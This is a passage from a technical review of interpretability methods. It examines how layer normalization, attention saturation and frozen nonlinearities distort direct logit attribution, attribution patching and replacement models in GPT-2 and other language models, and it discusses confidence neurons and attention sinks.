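Baroni and colleagues measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token, and divided the average size of the error by the average size of the true direct effect. This ratio was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control and zero in the LN-free model. The confidence intervals for the first two are wide and overlap (30 to 66% and 39 to 75%), so fine-tuning hasn't clearly made the method less accurate. The zero follows from the formula,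 since $\sigma' = \sigma$ when both are the same constant, so it only confirms that the code works.

Even in the original model, direct logit attribution divides up a logit exactly. The components' estimates share one $\sigma$, so they add up to the logit, apart from a constant offset. The true direct effects generally don't add up this way. In the earlier example of a stream made of 25 perpendicular vectors of equal length, suppose the vectors contribute equally to a logit of 20. Each gets an estimate of 0.8, a fair share of the total. But removing any one of them lowers $\sigma$ by 2%, which raises the rest from 19.2 to 19.6, so the true direct effect is only 0.4. The estimate is wrong only as a prediction of what happens when the component is removed, but researchers often use it that way.

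In an LN-free model, the two readings match. Baroni and colleagues suggest studying these models as stand-ins for the originals, but cautiously, because their internals are similar but not identical. An attribution that is exact for the LN-free model could still be wrong for the original GPT-2 if fine-tuning changed what the head does. It also covers only the direct path to the logits.

### Rescaling that looks like repair

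Interpretability researchers had already observed this error as part of what they call self-repair. When they delete a head, the logit often falls by less than the head's estimated contribution, as if the rest of the model were compensating. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports this in several model families and estimates that the final normalization may account for 30% of it. Rushing and Nanda had expected later heads and MLPs to explain nearly all of it.

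Their clearest evidence comes from heads in the last block of Pythia-160M. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding come after such a head. Any compensation must therefore come from $\sigma$. For one head, they looked at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. Setting its output to zero lowered $\sigma$ on all of these tokens. Replacing the output with its average lowered $\sigma$ on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the output from an unrelated text did so on 90.66%. For another head, setting the output to zero could raise the correct token's logit, although the head had been contributing positively to it. In the example above, this would happen if $\sigma$ fell by slightly more than 1%.

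Rushing and Nanda suggest that $\sigma$ falls because a head that strongly favours the correct token usually writes in a similar direction to other components that favour it, so removing the head shortens the residual stream. An unrelated output substituted for the head's is less likely to point the same way and restore the lost length.

The 49% therefore depends on how one removes the head. Baroni and colleagues subtract the head's whole output, which is the same as setting it to zero, and Rushing and Nanda warn that this can greatly change the length of the stream. Many researchers instead replace the output with an average or the output from another prompt. These replacements would probably give a smaller error, although nobody has measured it on the same heads and text.

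### Single logits and logit differences

The choice of a single logit probably matters even more. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a single logit can be large without making its token likely, but the error formula multiplies the whole logit. Rushing and Nanda partly avoid this by subtracting the average logit, whereas the formula Baroni and colleagues use keeps the average in.

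Circuit analysis often uses the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, such as "Mary" and "John". In the same formula, $w$ becomes the difference between two unembedding vectors, so the rescaling multiplies only the difference contributed by the rest of the stream. Suppose the rest of the stream contributes 20 to "Mary" and 17 to "John", and a head adds 0.2 to "Mary" alone. If removing the head lowers $\sigma$ by 0.5%, the difference from the rest of the stream grows from 3 to 3.015. The head's true effect on the logit difference is therefore 0.185, and the estimate of 0.2 is 8% too high. For the "Mary" logit alone, the same rescaling makes the estimate 100% too high.

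The advantage shrinks when the two tokens are far apart. With a remaining difference of 15, the error would be 0.075, more than half of the true effect. It is therefore safer to compare the right answer with a word of similar likelihood than with an arbitrary unlikely word.

Some direct evidence indicates that freezing $\sigma$ does little harm once the shared part of the logits drops out. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP with their averages. They measured the change in loss, which depends only on logit differences, both with the final $\sigma$ free to change and with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. A single neuron usually adds less to the stream than a head does, so this doesn't settle the question for heads, but it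 suggests that 49% is a poor guide to the error in most circuit analysis.

### Confidence neurons

Freezing $\sigma$ made a large difference for six other neurons in the same MLP, and in some cases removed most of the neuron's effect. Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, and Baroni and colleagues also call them confidence neurons. Their output weights are large but barely favour any token over another. Training penalizes large weights, so these would probably not stay this large unless they were useful.

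The confidence neurons can have large outputs without favouring any token because they write almost entirely in about a dozen directions that barely affect any logit. Stolfo and colleagues found that the singular values of the unembedding matrix, which measure how strongly it scales each of 768 perpendicular directions, fall close to zero after about the 755th. The matrix's dimensions don't require this, since it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits and could strongly scale all 768 directions.

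Adding a vector in these directions still makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger $\sigma$. This shrinks all the differences between logits by the same factor. If the best token's logit is 3 higher than that of the only other likely token, its probability is 0.953. If $\sigma$ rises by 20%, the difference shrinks to 2.5 and the probability to 0.924, but the ranking stays the same. A vector perpendicular to the stream must be about two thirds as long as the stream to raise $\sigma$ this much, which helps explain why the neurons' weights are so large.

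With a linear readout, a neuron can't flatten every prediction by itself. Its output always points along one fixed line, so it can lower the logits of particular tokens, but not of whichever token has the highest logit. Dividing by $\sigma$ lets the same neuron flatten any prediction. So normalization's nonlinearity has a specific function in a trained language model, as well as in the small networks that researchers built to show what it could compute.

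Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last MLP seems to serve as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues studied it by preventing its activation from rising above its average. In the normal model, the neuron slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right, but prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly expected "Mes" to continue with "otherapy", and the neuron limited the loss.

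Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of ordinary text, which makes the second half easy for induction heads to predict. When they held neuron 2378's activation at its first-half average, the entropy of the predictions in the second half fell by as much as 70%. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so the model became much more confident. Forcing three induction heads to attend only to the first token brought the neuron's activation nearly back to its first-half level. The neuron therefore seems to respond to a signal from the induction heads that the text is repeating.

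Direct logit attribution would give the neuron almost no credit, whether one scored a single logit or the difference between two, because the neuron's only substantial effect is on the quantity that the method freezes. Stolfo and colleagues also found such neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, so the problem isn't specific to GPT-2 or to LayerNorm.

If the neurons work only through $\sigma$, they should stop working when $\sigma$ is a constant, and Baroni and colleagues found that they do. The same three neurons ranked highest in all versions of GPT-2 Medium, including the LN-free one, where they still had large weights and favoured no particular token. In the original model, replacing all three with their averages lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. Both effects were smaller in the control, and neither measure changed in the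 LN-free model. Fine-tuning evidently didn't remove the neurons, but without the division by $\sigma$ they have almost no way to affect the logits.

The weaker effect in the control must come from fine-tuning. This may be partly because fine-tuning slightly reduced the number of directions that the unembedding ignores, in both the control and the LN-free model. In a web version of the work, Baroni and colleagues report that the top three confidence neurons have about a tenth as strong an effect in GPT-2 XL, the largest model, as in GPT-2 Small. The effect is also reversed, so these neurons seem to make XL slightly more confident. One therefore could not predict from GPT-2 Small how much a larger model would be affected by losing its confidence neurons.

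### Are LN-free models overconfident?

The LN-free GPT-2 Medium is more confident than the original. Its average entropy is 2.53, compared with 2.86, which is like choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens instead of 17.5. The extra confidence is not justified, since expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rises to 0.034.

The size of that rise depends on a figure that looks like a misprint. The preprint gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The estimate should fall inside its interval, so the intended figure is almost certainly 0.019, which is also close to the 0.022 that Baroni and colleagues report for the original XL. The error then rises by a factor of 1.8, rather than the 18 that the printed figure implies.

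Without layer normalization, the confidence neurons can no longer reduce the model's confidence, which could explain its lower entropy. But replacing the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers entropy by only a little over 3%, while the LN-free model's entropy is 12% lower. Weaker neurons of the same kind could account for some of the difference. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the top three in the control lowers its entropy to the LN-free model's level, about 2.785, but the two models' losses still differ by about 0.06, nearly the whole gap between them on the filtered Pile. Losing these neurons could account for the lower entropy in Small, but not for the worse predictions.

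The results for Medium also compare the LN-free model with the original rather than with the control, so part of the drop in entropy could come from fine-tuning. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues give figures for all three models, measured on 1,000 sequences of the filtered Pile:

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Control | LN-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
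| Loss minus entropy | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.187 |
| Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

In XL, the control is the most confident of the three models. The third row, average loss minus average entropy, is a simple check on whether that confidence is justified. The two would be equal if a model's probabilities were exactly right, so a positive difference means the model is overconfident. The difference grows by 0.041 from the original to the LN-free model, and 0.036 of that is already present in the control. By this measure, nearly all of the added overconfidence in XL comes from further training on OpenWebText.

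By contrast, the calibration error is the same in the original and the control and slightly higher in the LN-free model. It depends only on the model's confidence and whether its prediction was right, while loss and entropy depend on the whole distribution. By either measure, removing normalization adds little overconfidence in XL on ordinary text. The filtered data exclude the three sequences with losses in the thousands and millions. Baroni and colleagues conclude that all their LN-free models are significantly overconfident, but a comparison with the controls supports this much less strongly for XL than their figures for Medium suggest.

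Longer final vectors could also cause the overconfidence, since they produce larger logits once the final normalization is gone, and the auxiliary loss doesn't prevent this. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) keeps the final normalization by default. A model with only that normalization left would be a good test, because its confidence neurons could still work and its logits couldn't grow with the length of the final vector. Any remaining overconfidence would have to come from something else.

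Baroni and colleagues suspect that the heads and MLPs also contribute, because their inputs now vary more in size. Their slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

GPT-2 has at least one way to adjust its confidence that doesn't depend on $\sigma$. Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little information. They act on the logits directly, so removing the normalization doesn't necessarily disable them.

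### The first token and attention sinks

The first token's vector is also no longer unusually long in the LN-free models. In the LN-free GPT-2 Medium, its length stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, similar to the lengths of other tokens' vectors, whereas it grows to 3,600 in the original and the control.

With the frozen constants, this vector's keys and values would be about ten times too large if it kept its length, so training strongly favors shortening it.

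The auxiliary loss probably isn't the main reason the vector shortens, since the vector also shortens in runs without it. The loss also applies only at the final normalization, so it has little direct effect on the layers where the vector is longest.

In GPT-2 Medium, the long vector disappeared, but the share of heads with an attention sink fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Baroni and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives at least 30% of its attention. The drop is larger than the uncertainty in either figure, but fine-tuning may have caused part of it, because this is again a comparison with the original model. The threshold could also hide larger changes, because a head whose attention to the first token fell from 90% to 35% would still count.

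Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, help explain why sinks can outlast the long vector. In Llama and Qwen models, they trace the length of such vectors to a few entries with extreme values. One or two sublayers near the start of the network write these values into the stream, and a few near the end cancel them with values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, they first appear in the second block's MLP. There the SiLU is nearly a straight line for these tokens, so the MLP multiplies two linear projections of its input together. For the extreme entries, the result is roughly the square of how far the input points in one particular direction, and only a few tokens point that way strongly enough. (GPT-2's MLPs aren't gated, and in Medium most of the growth comes from attention instead.)

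In a model with normalization, the extra length makes the first token's direction very stable. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 360 turns a vector of length 360 by 45 degrees, but it turns one of length 3,600 by less than 6 degrees. The normalized vector is therefore almost the same from layer to layer. According to Sun and colleagues, it works like an extra set of fixed parameters, and heads can use it to form a sink.

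An attention sink only requires that the queries match the first token's key better than they match other keys. A long vector makes it easy to keep such a key constant, but other vectors can produce one too. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so heads may be able to recognise the first position by its direction alone. Sun and colleagues found that changing the normalization could suppress the extreme values and leave the sinks in place, and that a model could lose either without getting worse at predicting text. They conclude that sinks depend mainly on head size (the number of dimensions in which each head compares tokens) and on the lengths of the training texts. The LN-free GPT-2 Medium has the same head size as the original and started from its trained weights, so it is not surprising that most of its sinks remain.

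## Freezing all three at once and predicting interventions

Direct logit attribution freezes only the last normalization. Freezing every normalization, attention pattern and activation function at its values on one prompt turns the whole model into a set of matrices that describe exactly what it computed on that prompt. Predicting what the model would have done after an intervention is much harder, and the errors in these predictions are some of the best evidence about which nonlinearity matters most.

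### One matrix per token

Golden obtains the matrices by differentiating the model with one modification. The program treats every $\sigma$, every attention weight and the nonlinear factor in each MLP as constants. Programmers call this detaching a quantity, hence Golden's name for the result, the detached Jacobian. The modification affects only the derivative, so the model's predictions stay the same. It yields a matrix $J_i$ for each input token, with

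$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $y$ is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns.

The sum reproduces $y$ with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. These are roughly the rounding errors of the two number formats, so the method itself adds no error. The match follows from the construction. Each frozen operation gives the right output for the input at which Golden froze it, so the next operation receives the right input, and so on up to the last layer. (The linear layers in these models have no offsets. With offsets, the sum would also need a constant.)

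The match therefore doesn't measure how close the model is to linear. For any function and any nonzero input $x$ with output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ turns $x$ into $y$ exactly. The accuracy of Golden's matrices is no more surprising, though they are more informative because they follow the model's structure.

The same notation shows what goes wrong at other inputs. Write the model as $M(x)\,x$, where the matrix $M(x)$ contains all the multipliers. If the input changes by $\delta$, the output changes by

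$$M(x+\delta)(x+\delta) - M(x)\,x = M(x)\,\delta + \big[M(x+\delta) - M(x)\big](x+\delta).$$

The frozen map predicts the first term and omits the second, which is the change in the matrix multiplied by the whole new input. The second term can therefore be larger than the first even if the multipliers change only slightly. Golden considers this less important for language models because their inputs are always token embeddings from a fixed list. Prompts are limited to that list, but replacing one token with another is a large step, and researchers who intervene inside a model can change its vectors by any amount.

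For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect. The strongest directions correspond to tokens such as "bridge" and "highway". The output directions describe this prediction, because $y$ is a combination of them. The input directions are harder to interpret. They show which vectors the frozen matrix would respond to most strongly, but the model would use a different matrix for those vectors.

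In a pilot experiment, Golden took the matrix for "The Golden Gate", applied it to other prompts, and mixed the result into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B. The model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge". The matrix can evidently carry a topic into a new text, but this doesn't show that it can predict what the model would do with that text without the intervention.

### A replacement model that can respond to changes

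Ameisen and colleagues test their attribution graphs by intervening on features, so they need a frozen model that can still respond to those interventions. Their local replacement model freezes the attention patterns and every $\sigma$, as Golden does, but replaces the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The features keep their thresholds, so they can still switch on or off when earlier features change.

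By themselves, the transcoders lose a lot of information. Ameisen and colleagues put their largest set in place of the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, with attention and normalization running as usual. The most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of the test prompts. (They left out the easiest cases, in which the original was right with more than 80% confidence.)

The local replacement model therefore adds a constant error term for each layer and token, equal to the part of the MLP's output that the transcoders missed on the prompt. With these terms, every activation and logit matches the original exactly, but again only by construction. Transcoders that always output zero would match just as well, because the error terms would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

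A more useful measure is the share of the prediction one can trace back to the prompt through features. In one example graph, this share was 61%, and the remaining influence came from error terms, which a graph can't explain further. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the share was only 37% on the same prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. But a Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, and the local replacement model generally doesn't, because it leaves out changes in $\sigma$ and in the attention patterns. It can therefore give the wrong response even to a very small intervention.

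### Testing the graphs with interventions

To test whether the graphs predict real effects, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so the graph could correctly identify the most affected features and still be wrong about the size of the effects. The comparison also ignores whether a feature's activation rose or fell, because the graph's influence score has no sign.

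Some of this agreement may be automatic. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when the attention patterns are frozen, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct effect of one feature on another, because the effect depends on the same fixed weights they used to draw the graph. A harder test is whether a change continues along a chain of several features as the graph predicts.

A second test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both models at one token, then measured how each model's vectors changed from their normal values at every later layer. One layer after the intervention, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Both measures got worse with each further layer. The directions diverged gradually, while the error in size could become very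 large.

The two figures for the first layer are consistent. If the predicted movement has the right length but a cosine of 0.8 with the true one, the squared error is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The wrong direction is therefore enough to explain the error one layer on, although a prediction with the same cosine and 60% of the true length would give the same error. The large errors in length seem to develop later.

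Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalization causes them. A simple example shows how it could. Suppose an intervention adds a vector that is perpendicular to the stream and equally long. Each later layer reads the normalized stream and adds back half of the part that points in the new direction:

| Layers after the intervention | Length of the change, σ recomputed | Length of the change, σ frozen |
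|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 57.7 |

When the model recomputes $\sigma$, each layer can add at most 0.5, because the normalized vector has a fixed length. Every layer makes the change 50% longer if $\sigma$ is frozen.

However, the errors in size were worse for larger sets of transcoder features. Freezing $\sigma$ alone can't explain that, since it works the same way for every set, so the transcoders must contribute too. If a transcoder activates the wrong features, later transcoders receive the error as input, and with $\sigma$ frozen, nothing limits the error's growth. To separate the two causes, one could freeze $\sigma$ but keep the original MLPs, or use the transcoders but recompute $\sigma$.

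The test also doesn't measure the effect of freezing attention because, according to the appendix, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both the original model and its replacement. Without that freezing, the original model would also change where it attends, so the graphs may predict its behaviour less accurately than these figures suggest.

Their case studies show a similar weakness in predicting the sizes of effects. To change the model's answer, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation, because setting it to zero did too little. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

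*DifFRACT* builds the same kind of replacement model for FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images by removing noise in several steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step.

Its interventions are a better test than an exact match on the original input, because they run in the image generator with normal attention and normalization. Only the MLP that contains the chosen feature uses its transcoder. In one set of experiments, the interventions were meant to stop the model from giving an object its usual colour when the prompt asked for another. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and it destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active together with the target. This supports using the graph to choose features, but it doesn't test whether the graph predicts the size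 of their effects.

### Estimating interventions with a derivative

Most researchers looking for the important parts of a model use a simpler experiment called activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which of two people gives away a bag. They then copy one activation from the first run into the second and measure how much the prediction changes. Testing every activation this way requires a separate run for each, which is impractical for a large model. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

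Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with one derivative. If $a$ is the activation in the second run, $a'$ its value in the first, and $L$ the score of interest, the estimated effect is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}.$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give the estimates for every activation in the model. The estimates come from the tangent map, so they are only guaranteed to be accurate for small changes.

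In GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for attention heads and most MLP outputs, but bad for the first MLP and the whole residual stream. Nanda had expected almost perfect estimates for the stream near the last layer, because so little computation remains after it, and blamed normalization for the failure.

Suppose a part $y$ of the final stream determines which of two names the model predicts, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to it and has length $R$. Patching changes $y$ from −1 to 1. Apart from a constant factor, the normalized value is $y/\sqrt{R^2 + y^2}$, so the true change is $2/\sqrt{R^2+1}$. Extrapolating from the derivative at −1 gives only a fraction $R^2/(R^2+1)$ of that change. The fraction is 99% if the rest of the stream is ten times as long as $y$, but only 50% if the two are equally long.

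The frozen map is exact in this example because the vector has the same length before and after the patch. A derivative that includes the change in $\sigma$ correctly predicts that $\sigma$ starts to fall as $y$ moves from −1 towards zero, but not that it rises again on the way to 1. Nanda suggests treating $\sigma$ as a constant when computing the derivative. This can be the better approximation when researchers swap one realistic vector for another of similar length.

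### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the method in models of up to 12 billion parameters and found a different problem. Many queries and keys with large true effects received estimates close to zero. Patching these queries or keys often changed the attention weights a lot, which suggested that the softmaxes were saturated.

The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax. For a patched query, it combines the new query with the old keys to get the true new attention weights. It then subtracts the old weights and multiplies the difference by the derivative of the score with respect to the weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs. In a test on Pythia-12B, AtP\* removed many of the false negatives.

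AtP\* corrects for softmax saturation only when the patched activation is a query or key. If patching an earlier head or MLP changes where a later head attends, the estimate still relies on the derivative of the later head's softmax.

Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives that can occur when an activation's direct effect on the prediction nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the derivative makes the indirect effect 5% too strong, the estimated total is 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value. Any small error in a later softmax or GELU could cause this, so no single operation is mainly responsible. To detect such cases, they block the derivative through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. If blocking a layer removes most of the indirect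 effect, the direct effect is no longer mostly cancelled, which raises the average.

Nanda attributed errors in patching whole residual streams to normalization. The saturation errors occur for single queries and keys, so Nanda's explanation doesn't contradict Kramár and colleagues.

### Accuracy after removing normalization

The LN-free models make it possible to test Nanda's explanation. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 name-completion prompts, in the original GPT-2 Small, the fine-tuned control and the LN-free model. They patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to work badly.

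For each layer, they added up the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive number means that removing normalization helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Errors were slightly larger on average without normalization, but the difference varied too much between layers to show a clear effect in either direction.

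The errors in GPT-2 Small should have fallen sharply if the division by $\sigma$ were their main cause and fine-tuning had changed nothing else. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. Their score is a difference between logits, so the final softmax over the vocabulary doesn't affect it. That leaves the attention patterns and the GELUs. All three models had both, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

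It also doesn't show that normalization caused no errors in the original model. In an LN-free model, a patch that increases the norm of the residual stream also enlarges the inputs to later heads and MLPs. This could increase the errors from softmax and GELU enough to offset the gain from removing $\sigma$. Errors from different operations can also have opposite signs, so removing one source could make the total error larger.

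### Freezing the derivative

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes only the derivative, not the model. It treats $\sigma$, the attention weights and the activation functions' multipliers as constants, much as Golden does, and uses the resulting derivative in Nanda's formula. For gated MLPs, it halves the derivative of the product, which gives the average of the two maps obtained by freezing one factor or the other. The method needs no more runs than attribution patching, and other papers have adopted it, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026).

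On 100 pairs of name-completion prompts, the frozen map predicted the effects of activation patching better than the true derivative did. The largest reported gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The frozen map was also clearly better for residual streams, including those in GPT-2 Small, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller.

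An incorrect derivative can give better predictions than the true one when patches are large, as they often are. In the SiLU example, the frozen map taken at 1 was more accurate at −1 than the tangent map. Correlation also exaggerates the contrast in GPT-2 Large, because a few extreme estimates can reduce a correlation to almost zero even if the others are good. The first MLP, for which Nanda found the derivative unreliable, could produce such estimates.

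Freezing the attention patterns may also work well for these prompts. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people. If the names change places throughout the sentence, the right answer stays at the same position, so a head that copies it can keep the same pattern and copy a different name. If only the giver's name changes, the head has to attend to a different position, and a frozen map would attribute none of the effect to the components that redirect its attention.

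Jafari and colleagues froze all the operations together, so their results don't show which one caused the improvement. Baroni and colleagues' result suggests that it wasn't $\sigma$ alone, at least for the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, because removing $\sigma$ there didn't help. The comparison is loose, since Jafari's team measured correlations in the original model and Baroni's team measured absolute errors in a fine-tuned one.

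### Changing one part of the derivative at a time

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an experiment by Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method makes three changes to the derivative:

- It treats $\sigma$ as a constant.
- It halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, which happens twice in attention and once in a gated MLP.
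- It computes the derivative of the attention softmax as if the weights were more evenly spread.

The last change addresses redundancy between tokens, which is a separate problem from saturation. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and the same value, lowering either score moves weight to the other token and leaves the output unchanged. Lowering both scores is necessary to show that the head relies on them. The ordinary derivative is near zero, which correctly estimates the effect of changing one score, so this isn't an error in attribution patching. Edin and colleagues want to estimate the effect of changing both scores together, and they acknowledge that this isn't always the right effect to estimate.

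They then left out one change at a time in five models. The scores below, averaged over six datasets, measure how much a prediction worsens when one removes the input tokens that the method ranks as most important, so higher is better.

| Model | All three changes | Without constant σ | Without halving | Without the softmax change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
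| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Holding $\sigma$ constant helps in four of the five models. In Qwen-2.5 3B it lowers this score, but on five of the six datasets it improves the other measure that Edin and colleagues used. The softmax change makes little difference. Spreading out the weights is only a rough correction, and a better one might help more, so this doesn't mean that softmax causes smaller errors than normalization.

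Halving matters most in every model except Llama-3.2 1B, but the type of intervention favours it. For a product such as $x^2$, the derivative predicts a change of $2x(x'-x)$ when $x$ becomes $x'$, and halving gives $x(x'-x)$. The true change is $(x+x')(x'-x)$, so halving is exact when $x'$ is zero, while the full derivative is better for small changes. Edin and colleagues score the removal of tokens, which is much closer to setting $x'$ to zero. They also halve the products in attention and in the gated MLPs together, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. None of the three changes affects the derivative of the activation function itself.

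### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the true derivative and add the next term of the Taylor series. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the main error of attribution patching is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to that activation. Computing this term doesn't require building all of $H$, and takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. For large patches, they split the change into several equal steps and apply the correction at each step.

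In the earlier two-token example, reversing a score gap of 5 changed the output by −1.97, while the derivative predicted only −0.13. One second-order correction gives −0.79, and five steps give −1.99. The five-step estimate is nearly exact because the later steps start where the softmax is no longer saturated. In Llama-3.1 8B, a five-step correction reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

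Zhang and Wang also asked whether the error comes from the patched component's own nonlinearity or from the network after it. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the activation function with that of the whole network. The network's was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, worse than no correction. The curvature of a neuron's own GELU or SiLU is therefore not enough to predict the effect of patching it.

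$H$ combines the curvature of the attention, MLPs and normalization that come after a neuron. Zhang and Wang's calculation could also separate the three. If we recomputed $\delta^\top H \delta$ with only the later attention patterns held constant, the difference from the original value would measure how much of the leading error depends on those patterns. We could do the same for the MLPs' multipliers and for $\sigma$. The three differences needn't add up to the total, because the operations affect one another, but they would all come from a single unmodified model, with the same prompts and patches.
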